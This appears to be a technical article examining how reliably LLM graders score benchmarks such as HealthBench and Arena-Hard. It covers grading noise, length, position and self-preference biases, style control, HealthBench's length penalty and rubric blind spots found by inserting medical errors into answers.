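The smaller sample explains little of the difference in scores. The gap for o3 is more than four standard errors, and the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Hard subset is about eleven. These calculations assume a random sample, but the commands that Inspect Evals published only cap the run at 250 conversations. Even on the full set, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score differs by six points.

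Google had withdrawn the Gemini version used in the original study, so a change in the tested model could explain part of Gemini's difference. It cannot explain Claude's difference, because Inspect Evals tested the same version from February 2025, though the settings may have differed.

Random variation in the grading has little effect on scores averaged over many conversations. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study of HealthBench's mental health conversations, reports that OpenAI's code runs the grader at a temperature of 0.5. Some verdicts will therefore change on a rerun. Suppose each rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and a rerun reverses 10% of the verdicts, with reversals equally likely to raise or lower the score. A single conversation's score would typically change by 0.10, but the average over 250 conversations would change by only about 0.006.

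That leaves the grader as the most likely cause. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same software as Inspect Evals but with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On its sample of conversations, o3 scored 0.61, almost exactly the published figure.

The direction of the differences also suggests that the grader caused them. GPT-4o mini mostly gave high-scoring models lower scores than GPT-4.1 had, and low-scoring models higher ones. On HealthBench Consensus, where models meet most criteria, it raised three models' error rates from 8–12% to 19–22%. A grader would have this effect if it more often marked met criteria as unmet and unmet criteria as met. If it reversed 20% of verdicts at random, a model that met 98% of the criteria would appear to meet 79%, and one that met 2% would appear to meet 21%.

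### Similar agreement, different scores

Inspect Evals found that three graders, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not differ significantly on the physician-labelled items. This does not necessarily contradict the finding above, because the test did not compare GPT-4o mini with the official grader, and graders that agree with physicians to a similar degree may still give different scores.

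Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, had three graders score Qwen3-32B on HealthBench Hard:

| Grader | Macro-F1 against physicians | Qwen3-32B's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.147 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-32B itself | 0.670 | 0.288 |

Kimi K2 is only 0.016 behind GPT-4.1 in macro-F1, but the score it gave was 70% higher.

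This can happen because physicians marked most of the labelled items as met, so those items barely test how a grader treats unmet criteria, which are much more common on the Hard subset. In Ren's test, Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron 253B had the same macro-F1, but their error rates imply that they marked 90% and 86% of the labelled items as met. If they made errors at the same rates on answers that met only 30% of the criteria, they would mark 68% and 59% of the criteria as met. Both figures would be far too high, and the gap between the two graders would double.

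Outside medicine, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) also found that changing the instructions or the grading model rarely affected accuracy much but did affect leniency. Ten reasoning models judged whether 600 answers were correct. Detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) also regraded saved HealthBench answers. A small Qwen model scored 7.0 out of 100 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 24.4 with a more lenient one. A third grader, gpt-oss-120b, gave scores closer to GPT-4.1's but raised low scores and lowered high ones. It gave a second small Qwen model 10.6 instead of 5.2, which put that model ahead of the first, and gave the medical model Baichuan-M2 29.4 instead of 34.5.

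Changing the grader usually affects the scores more than the ranking. When *Judging the Judges* (2026) replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-5.3-Flash on 3,931 conversations, the scores of seven models fell by 0.7 to 5.1 points, but only 3 of the 21 pairs changed order. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reached the same conclusions about which of three methods worked best whether the grader was GPT-4.1 or o3. On HealthBench Professional, *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) found that two graders' scores differed by up to 3.6 points. The differences reversed the order of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B, which one grader had put 1.9 points apart.

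### The Judge Reliability Harness

A grader may also change its verdict when the answer changes in a way that should not matter. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND for testing this. The software makes altered copies of answers that already have a grade. Extra blank lines, indentation or a paraphrase should not change the grade. The grade should change if a model rewrites the answer so that it breaks the rubric. The software also submits exact copies.

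The four graders were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often, on average, they gave the expected grade on three of the tasks. HarmBench and FORTRESS test whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or could help someone misuse AI.

| Change to the answer | School essays (marks from 1 to 6) | HarmBench (yes/no) | FORTRESS (mainly yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
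| None (exact copy) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Layout only | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Rewritten to break the rubric | – | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb graders more than wording changes do. The essay results do not support this well, because the graders did about as badly on exact copies as on copies with a new layout. On the other two tasks, new layouts lowered the results by up to 18 points. But most tests used only about ten answers, so one answer could move a grader's result by ten points.

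The low figures for essays partly reflect a strict standard, since a mark of 4 instead of 5 counts as a failure. The 50% on FORTRESS is more worrying, because it means that half the time the graders did not change their verdict on answers that a model had rewritten to deserve the opposite one. No grader was the most reliable on every task, and Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest, did at least as well overall as the more expensive ones.

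### Whether overall verdicts follow from the criteria

Arena-Hard leaves the grader to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness against each other. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested how well a grader's overall verdicts follow from its ratings of separate qualities.

The study used Arena-Hard's prompts but gave the grader new instructions. The grader first compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The study then fitted a statistical model to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings. If the grader always combined the ratings in the same way, the prediction would be nearly perfect.

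| Grader | Variation in overall verdicts that the ratings did not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71–90% |

The rank correlation between ratings was also above 0.93 for most pairs of qualities, so five ratings carried little more information than one. Conciseness was an exception, but it had little influence on the overall verdict.

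Part of the unexplained share has causes other than inconsistency. The grader's instructions were to decide for each prompt how much each quality should count, but the statistical model used the same weights for every prompt. A grader that reasonably gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in a poem would therefore look less consistent than it was. DeepSeek-R1-32B also failed to return readable ratings in roughly 13% to 17% of comparisons, which the study counted as "no preference". All four graders are also weaker than the official ones. The study is good evidence that some graders do not apply the criteria they receive, but it does not measure how well GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 follows Arena-Hard's real instructions.

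Once Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into win rates, the five ratings explained 99.8% of the variation between models. They argue that the conversion hides the disorder in the verdicts. Part of the improvement comes from averaging, which also kept GPT-4.1 mini's score steady while a fifth of its outcomes changed.

### Which uses can tolerate the changes

This kind of noise does not change the ranking of two models whose scores are far apart. In Ayyagari's study, no model switched between beating the baseline overall and losing to it across any grader's ten runs. A 20-point lead on Arena-Hard is also much larger than the change in score from rerunning the grading (one point) or from changing the instructions or the grader (four points).

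A lead of two or three points may be noise, especially if the two scores come from different graders. Many published improvements are similarly hard to distinguish from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated the smallest difference that would stand out on several benchmarks scored from 0 to 5. That minimum ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median reported improvement was 0.28.

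The noise matters most when verdicts are used to label single answers. Suppose a developer compares two gradings of a 500-prompt test to find the prompts on which a new version got worse. At the rate in Yorke's study, about 106 outcomes would change even if the answers were identical. Counting only full reversals, from a win to a loss or back, would cut this to about 10. Yorke suggests that the same problem could affect training data built from such verdicts and safety reviews that rely on them, but did not test either.

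One verdict on a rubric can determine whether an answer looks acceptable. In the stroke example, the ambulance criterion is worth 10 of 25 points, so changing the verdict on it alone moves the score by 0.40.

Repeating the grading and taking the most common verdict helps, but some questions need many repeats. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 13.6% of verdicts changed on average when grading was repeated at a temperature of 1. The least stable 28% of questions needed at least 15 runs for a verdict that was 90% dependable.

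## Grader preferences for length, formatting, position and their own outputs

Repeating the grading does not correct a bias that the grader shows every time. The best-known example is a preference for longer answers, which is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. A reply to a question about insulin has to be longer to cover both low blood sugar and the fear of needles than to cover only low blood sugar, and a grader is right to prefer it for covering more. Preferring a reply that is longer because it gives the same warning three times would be a bias. The verdicts alone do not distinguish these cases, because the longer answer wins in both.

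### Telling a model to write more

Li and colleagues tested Arena-Hard v0.1 by instructing three models to change how they wrote. One instruction was to explain things "with as much detail as possible". Others asked for no Markdown (the notation chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists) or as much as possible. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers. The table gives the win rates with and without style control, the statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments that models write in.

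| Model | Instruction | Average length | Win rate | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 606 | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| | more detail | 834 | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| | much Markdown | 601 | 44.9% | 34.9% |
| | no Markdown | 522 | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | none | 729 | 78.6% | 75.5% |
| | more detail | 1,035 | 80.0% | 71.2% |
| | much Markdown | 793 | 74.5% | 69.3% |
| | no Markdown | 574 | 61.7% | 62.5% |
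| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 323 | 23.1% | 33.2% |
| | more detail | 416 | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| | much Markdown | 328 | 22.0% | 27.9% |
| | no Markdown | 269 | 18.0% | 30.4% |

Asking for detail raised Llama's win rate by 9 points but Gemini's by only 1.4, although Gemini added more text. Length does not always help. Asking Gemini to be chatty lengthened its answers to 808 tokens but lowered its win rate by 10 points.

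Extra Markdown barely raised Llama's win rate and slightly lowered those of the other two models, while a ban on Markdown lowered all three, Gemini's by 17 points. The answers without Markdown were also 14% to 21% shorter, so some of that drop may be due to length.

No human raters judged these answers, so it is unclear how much of Llama's gain the extra detail justified. Other differences in set-up can matter as much as the instruction did. For example, the same Llama model has a win rate of 55.7% on the paper's main leaderboard, with answers about as long as its ordinary ones here.

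### Style control

Style control adds terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula that produces the win rate. With the baseline model's score fixed at 0, the formula for one comparison becomes:

P(tested model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and the matching γ is how strongly that feature sways the grader. The four features are length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. For length:

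z₁ = (tested length − baseline length) / (tested length + baseline length)

Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives only 0.02, although both gaps are 20 tokens. (Li and colleagues also rescale these values, which the example below leaves out.) The fit estimates *s* and the γs together, but the style-controlled win rate uses only *s*, which amounts to predicting the result if both answers had the same style.

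Suppose a model's answers average 600 tokens against the baseline's 400, so *z₁* is 0.2, and the model wins 60% of comparisons. If γ₁ is 1.5 and formatting makes no difference:

s + 1.5 × 0.2 = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so s = 0.11

The style-controlled win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.11)), or about 53%. The adjustment has removed 7 points.

Style control is accurate only if γ₁ measures the grader's bias and nothing else. Every model in Arena-Hard faces the same opponent, so if a model's answers were always 50% longer than the baseline's, the fit could not separate its quality from its length. γ₁ therefore has to be estimated from whether a model wins more often on prompts where its answer is unusually long. But an answer may be unusually long because the model solved the whole problem on that prompt and only part of it on others. In that case γ₁ includes the value of a complete solution, and style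 control penalises models for being thorough. If half of the length effect in the example were deserved, the right γ₁ would be 0.75 and the fair win rate 56%, not 53%. γ₁ can also be too small, because a model that rambles when it is stuck will lose on the prompts where it writes most.

The adjustment shows signs of overcorrection. If the extra detail was harmless padding, a perfect adjustment would leave each model's win rate unchanged, but the detailed versions scored 1.9 to 4.3 points below the ordinary ones. Either the added detail made the answers worse or the adjustment removed too much. Gemini without Markdown, however, still lost 13 points after the adjustment, compared with 17 before it.

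None of the one-sentence instructions that Li and colleagues tried raised a model's style-controlled score. They conclude that nobody can game these scores through length or Markdown, but training a model toward the grader is a much stronger test.

Across models, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard score and average answer length was weak, at 0.13, and fell to −0.03 with style control. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the longest answers on the leaderboard, averaging 861 tokens, but had a win rate of only 21.3%. Length bias was far from determining the ranking, but it matters when two models are similar in quality and one writes much more.

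The best argument for style control is that it brought Arena-Hard closer to human votes that had been similarly adjusted for style. This match shows that graders and voters rank the models similarly once style is set aside, but voters may still have valued style. A style-controlled win rate is therefore the better guide to the substance of a model's answers, as far as the adjustment can isolate it, while an unadjusted win rate is closer to which answers the grader would pick.

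### Have newer graders lost the preference for length?

*Reliability without Validity*, a study from June 2026, suggests that graders have largely lost their length bias over the last two generations of models. It collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders made by nine companies. On MT-Bench, it measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the grader's verdict, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Every grader scored below 0.011. The study contrasts this with research from around 2023, in which length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts.

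The figures do not show a decline, however. Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-4o date from April and May 2024, around the time of Arena-Hard's release, and have correlations of 0.008 and 0.003. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, has a correlation of 0.002. With 2,391 pairs of answers, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, so the differences between these graders are well within chance. If the bias did disappear, it did so before most of the 21 graders existed, yet a GPT-4 Turbo grader rewarded Llama's longer answers in the Arena-Hard experiment. The measure may miss some of the effect.

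The correlation also doesn't account for quality. If the longer answers in MT-Bench were somewhat better on average, an accurate grader would show a positive correlation, and a figure near zero could mean a slight bias against length. The study used one set of grading instructions, with the models' reasoning switched off or restricted where possible, and warns against applying the result to other instructions. The result is a good reason not to assume that every current grader has a strong length bias in pairwise comparison, but it is still worth checking for one.

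### Why rubrics reward length even with a fair grader

On HealthBench, the preference for length comes mostly from the scoring rule. Even if the grader judged every criterion correctly, longer answers would still tend to score higher.

Suppose a rubric has 30 positive points, and a model could add a 500-character paragraph that has a one-in-five chance of meeting another five-point criterion. On average the paragraph gains:

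0.2 × 5/30 = 0.033, or 3.3 points out of 100

Adding a paragraph of cautious general advice to a HealthBench answer will rarely lower its score. A paragraph that meets no criterion leaves the score unchanged, and only a criterion with negative points can reduce it. An Arena-Hard grader can penalize padding because it is instructed to consider whether the answer is concise. A HealthBench grader can penalize length only if the physician who wrote the rubric included a criterion for it.

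Better graders would therefore not solve the problem. OpenAI's solution is to charge for length.

### HealthBench's length adjustment

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, each additional 500 characters costs 1.47 points out of 100, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses:

(4,000 − 2,000) / 500 × 1.47 = 5.88 points

A raw score of 60 becomes 54.12. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate, so a 1,000-character answer gains 2.94 points. OpenAI does not include details of the penalty in the tested models' prompts.

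The rate differs widely between the four versions of the benchmark. The last three columns show the averages for GPT-6 Astra:

| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | Change for a 4,000-character answer | Length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | −5.88 | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | −11.96 | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | −15.68 | 1,697 | 34.2 | 36.6 |
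| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | −0.80 | 1,742 | 95.4 | 95.5 |

The adjustment lowers Astra's score on Professional by 3.5 points and raises it on the other three, where its answers are shorter than 2,000 characters. The very low rate on Consensus makes sense because models already meet nearly all its criteria, so longer answers can add little to their scores.

At these rates, the speculative paragraph's average gain of 3.3 points is more than twice its length penalty on Professional, slightly above the penalty on HealthBench and below it on HealthBench Hard. The adjustment discourages padding that has little chance of meeting a criterion, but on Professional even a paragraph with a one-in-ten chance would raise the expected score.

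Because of the bonus for short answers, an empty answer that met no criteria, positive or negative, would have a raw score of 0 but an adjusted score of 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. A low adjusted score on that subset can therefore reflect brevity more than medical content, so reports should always include the raw score and the average length with it.

The adjustment, like style control, treats useful and useless text alike. A 4,000-character referral letter loses the same 5.88 points as a 4,000-character reply to a simple question, even if the clinician asked for a full letter. More than a quarter of the tasks on Professional involve writing and documentation. Unlike style control, the adjustment uses a fixed penalty, so anyone can check the arithmetic or undo the adjustment.

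### How the adjustment changes a ranking

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows how much can depend on this charge. NAVER, a South Korean technology company, trained KMed-31B from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B for hospitals that cannot send patient data outside. Its headline claim is the highest unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard among the models it compared. An appendix gives both kinds of score for four models, without extended reasoning:

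| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0 | 18.5 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

On the Hard subset, KMed-31B drops from first to third after adjustment. Its lead over the model it came from shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8, a loss of almost two thirds. On Professional, the lead shrinks by about a quarter. The empty answer described above would score less than three points below Gemma on the adjusted Hard scale.

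Because the penalty is proportional to length, the gap between the two scores shows how long the answers were. On the Hard subset, KMed-31B averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. According to the report, nothing in KMed-31B's training explicitly limited length. Its longer answers did meet more of the physicians' criteria, so the raw gain is real, but some patients and doctors would not want answers that long.

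The two leading models on Professional also change places after the length adjustment. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before it and trails by 1.3 after it. By the same calculation, Claude wrote about 5,500 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Sol about 3,100. OpenAI set the penalty at 1.47 points per 500 characters, and Claude would still lead if it were below about 1.19.

There is no evidence here that OpenAI chose the penalty rate to favour its own models, and some penalty for length is clearly reasonable. But which of these two models ranks higher on HealthBench Professional depends as much on the penalty per 500 characters as on the medical quality of their answers. Scores are also comparable only within one test. For example, NAVER's raw score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Hard subset is 7.5 points higher than OpenAI's published score.

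### Position

Position bias is easier to detect than length bias. Length can be a sign of quality, but the order in which the grader receives two answers never is, so swapping them should exactly reverse the verdict.

Suppose a tested model has the better answer on 60% of prompts, but on a random 20% of prompts the grader simply picks whichever answer comes first. If the tested model's answer always comes first, its win rate is:

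0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%

If the grader judges both orders, each model wins once on those prompts:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%

Because graders can favor an answer for its position, Arena-Hard has the grader judge each prompt twice, swapping the order of the two answers. When position decides both verdicts, they cancel out to a tie. The swap doesn't show which answer the grader would have preferred on those prompts without the bias, so the win rate ends up slightly closer to 50% than it should be.

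*Reliability without Validity* measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in one position. It also recorded the flip rate, the share of pairs for which swapping the answers changed which one won. These are seven of the graders:

| Grader | Repeatability | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
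| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

(Repeatability and position bias are for MT-Bench. Repeatability is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that is 1 when every rerun gives the same verdicts.)

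Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader in the study but also the most biased by position, with one position winning about 69% of its comparisons. A developer who only reran the same grading would have judged it nearly perfect. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable but had little overall position bias. Its verdicts still changed almost as often as Qwen's when the order was swapped, partly because they also changed when the order stayed the same. A low average bias can therefore mask many order-dependent verdicts that cancel out.

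JudgeBench consists of harder questions, including mathematics and programming, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The median flip rate there was 17%, compared with 9% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o mini's rate tripled to 38%, and the rate for GPT-4.1, the alternative grader for Arena-Hard v2.0, more than doubled. These increases matter for Arena-Hard because BenchBuilder selected difficult, technical prompts for it.

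Position bias also depends on the exact version of the grader. The official grader for v2.0 is Gemini 2.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of 0.125. Newer models are not always less biased, since GPT-5.4 had a stronger position bias than GPT-4.1. Grading both orders protects the win rate against most of this bias. A developer who grades in only one order to save money needs to know which grader is used and how it behaves on prompts of similar difficulty.

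HealthBench avoids this particular bias because its grader reads one answer at a time.

### Self-preference

A grader may also favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from text by humans and other models more often than chance. After extra training, the models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly.

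Showing that a grader prefers its own answers isn't enough, because they may be better. If GPT-4 picks GPT-4's answer over a weak model's 90% of the time, most people would do the same. Measuring self-preference requires an outside standard, such as expert judgments of the same answers:

self-preference = (grader's score − experts' score, for its own answers) − (grader's score − experts' score, for other models' answers)

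Suppose a grader gives its own answers 70 and a rival's 60, while experts give them 60 and 52. The grader is lenient with both, scoring its own answers 10 points higher than the experts do and the rival's 8 points higher. Its self-preference is the difference, 2 points.

The HealthBench Hard experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how easily a lenient grader can be mistaken for one that favors its own answers. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers almost twice the score that GPT-4.1 gave them. Most of that gap cannot be self-preference, because Kimi K2, another company's model, scored the same answers only 0.038 lower than Qwen did. To find out whether the remaining 0.038 is self-preference, someone would have to compare how Qwen and Kimi grade other models' answers.

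*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested self-preference on questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where responses could be checked against correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own responses more, mostly because those responses were better. The preference was harmful when the grader's own response was wrong, and in those cases stronger models were more likely to prefer it anyway. Having the grader write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced the problem. Arena-Hard's grader, which works without a reference answer, can make the same kind of error.

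Self-preference can extend to other models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that graders favoured models trained on text from the grader itself or from a closely related model. Many small models are trained on the output of larger ones, so a model trained on a grader's output may come from a different company.

### Arena-Hard's grader and its baseline

Li and colleagues looked for self-preference in Arena-Hard v0.1 by comparing its ranking with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, OpenAI's five models ranked an average of 0.6 places higher than voters ranked them, and Anthropic's four ranked an average of one place lower. The paper gives 0.8 for Anthropic, apparently because it divided the total by five instead of four. No model moved more than two places.

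Measured against human votes, this is the pattern that self-preference would produce. But the shifts are small, and with twenty models, many of them close together, a change of one place is often noise. GPT-4 Turbo might also favor some feature that OpenAI's models share, such as longer answers, rather than its own family's text as such. Either preference would bias a comparison between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic one. The remedy depends on the cause, because style control could remove a length effect but not a preference for familiar phrasing.

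The baseline model adds a complication that rankings by company can hide. In the creative-writing part of v2.0, the baseline is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the official grader is Google's Gemini 2.5. Suppose the grader adds 0.2 to the Bradley–Terry score of every Google answer. Another company's model that writes exactly as well as the baseline then has a win rate of:

1 / (1 + e^0.2) = 45%

An equally good Google model would get 50%, because both answers receive the bonus. Every outside model's win rate would be too low, but the order of the outside models would stay the same. The same could happen on the hard prompts when a developer uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader, because the baseline there is OpenAI's o3-mini.

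Yorke's tests of other graders provide only slight evidence about self-preference. GPT-4.1 mini is more closely related to GPT-4.1 than o3-mini is, and its score fell when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader, as expected if GPT-4.1 favors similar models. But its score hardly changed when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the grader.

### OpenAI's graders on HealthBench

On HealthBench, an OpenAI model grades OpenAI models and their competitors. On HealthBench Professional, the grader, GPT-5.4, also grades its own responses. At launch, it was the leading general model, 1.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. A very small self-preference could account for that lead. If all criteria were positive and worth the same, wrongly marking one more criterion in ninety as met in its own responses would be enough.

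HealthBench's rubrics leave less room for favouritism than Arena-Hard's instructions do, because some criteria are factual checks, such as whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. But other criteria call for judgment, such as whether an explanation is clear enough, and a grader could be more generous on these when the wording resembles its own.

GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians is only partly reassuring, because an overall macro-F1 does not show whether the grader errs in favor of OpenAI's answers more often than in favor of others. Testing for this would require separate error rates for each company's models, measured against physicians' verdicts.

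Regrading with another company's model is cheaper, but the results so far are mixed. When *Judging the Judges* replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-5.3-Flash, few models changed rank, so the original ranking was not mainly due to the grader being OpenAI's. But one model lost 4.4 points more than another, four times GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 4.7. The uneven drop could come from self-preference or from the two graders' different standards.

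OpenAI's graders do not share a single standard. Switching the grader from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4o mini lowered o3's score by nine points and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by four, so both changes worked against OpenAI's own model. This shows that coming from the same company as a model is a poor predictor of how generously a grader will score it, but it does not rule out self-preference.

Task selection should have the opposite effect. According to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI chose the conversations partly because they were difficult for its own models, which should lower those models' scores relative to competitors'. The net effect is unknown unless both effects are measured. This uncertainty matters for a lead of one or two points over another company's model, but not for large differences such as GPT-6 Astra's lead of 18.5 adjusted points over GPT-5, since the gap is so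 wide and both models come from OpenAI.

### Panels of graders

The usual remedy is to combine graders from different companies. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 82.1% | 89.5% |
| Rank correlation with voters | 93.2% | 95.2% | 96.5% |
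| Average shift of OpenAI's models | +0.6 | – | −0.4 |
| Average shift of Anthropic's models | −1.0 | – | +0.5 |

(A positive shift means that the models ranked higher than voters had put them. The two figures for Anthropic are recalculated from the individual shifts.)

The panel was slightly better than either grader on the first three measures. Its effect on self-preference is less clear. The average shifts became smaller and changed direction, but the individual models did not move closer to their human ranks. With the panel, Claude 2.1 ranked three places too high and one version of GPT-4 ranked two places too low. Counting errors in either direction, the nine models were off by a total of eight places with the panel and seven with GPT-4 Turbo alone. Li and colleagues checked only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so their comparison does not show whether adding a Google grader helped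 Google's models.

Averaging scores across a panel of graders from different companies reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose every grader adds 4 points to models from its own company. A panel of one OpenAI and one Google grader would add 2 points to each of those companies' models and nothing to Anthropic's. Adding an Anthropic grader would give all three companies about 1.3 points each, but a start-up with no grader on the panel would still be at a disadvantage.

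Excluding each company's grader from judging its own models is meant to prevent self-preference, but it also gives different models different graders. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 scored the same answers 10 points apart, far more than any self-preference in this example. Using only graders from companies with no model in the comparison avoids both problems, provided none of the tested models was trained on the panel's output.

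A panel also does not remove a preference that all its members share, such as one for length, and it cannot correct for a rubric that gives points for additional content without penalizing the extra length.

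## Errors that a rubric does not ask about

A HealthBench grader judges only the criteria in the rubric, which physicians wrote before the model answered. An error can lower the score only if it changes the verdict on at least one criterion. **Coverage** is the share of an answer's important merits and errors that the rubric's criteria capture. It depends on what the physicians foresaw, and they could not foresee every mistake a model might make.

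Suppose a parent asks how to treat a three-year-old's fever, and the model replies: "Offer plenty to drink. If she is uncomfortable, give paracetamol, 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days or she becomes drowsy." A second reply is identical except that the dose is 1,500 mg per kilogram. For a 14-kilogram child, that is 21 grams, or 42 standard tablets.

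| Criterion | Points | 15 mg per kg | 1,500 mg per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends fluids | 4 | met | met |
| Suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen for discomfort | 5 | met | met |
| Bases the dose on the child's weight | 5 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs that need a doctor | 8 | met | met |
| Recommends aspirin | −9 | not met | not met |

Both versions score 22/22, although the second could kill the child. Every verdict the grader gave is correct. Farrow and colleagues begin their study with a similar pair, in which a hundredfold overdose leaves the score almost unchanged.

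### One error in each answer

To find out how often this happens, Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged answers from OpenAI's o3. They used 500 HealthBench conversations, HealthBench Professional, and 521 English cases from LiveMedBench, a rubric benchmark built from medical cases people posted online.

The researchers listed 13 kinds of error that earlier studies had found in medical chatbots, and revised the list with clinicians. For each answer, two models labelled the kinds of error that could occur in it. (An answer that mentions no medicine can't contain a dosing error.) If both models labelled a kind of error as possible, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserted an error of that kind without using the rubric. A program then checked that the edit was small, which for a dosing error meant changing at most six tokens. Another model checked that the error was of the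 intended kind, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. A failed edit was retried once.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two to a pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. One altered answer, about a child's ear infection, suggested aspirin for pain instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected, one because aspirin can cause children to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

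The sample had nine pairs for each kind of error. All the reviewers agreed that every wrong dose, wrong threshold and case of under-triage (telling someone who needs urgent care to wait) could matter. They were divided on fabricated evidence. One altered answer cited an invented registry of 15,000 hair transplants to support a correct figure. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the treatment, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to agree to surgery.

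### Paired AUROC

The researchers had both versions of every answer graded with the benchmark's own rubric and usual grader, then compared the two scores. **Paired AUROC** summarises how well the scores tell the versions apart:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

Suppose that in ten pairs the original scores higher three times, the altered version scores higher once, and six pairs tie. The paired AUROC is 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6. A perfect rubric gets 1, and one that always scores both versions the same or ranks them at random gets 0.5.

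| Benchmark | Criteria per question | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2–31 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2–18 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1–5 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

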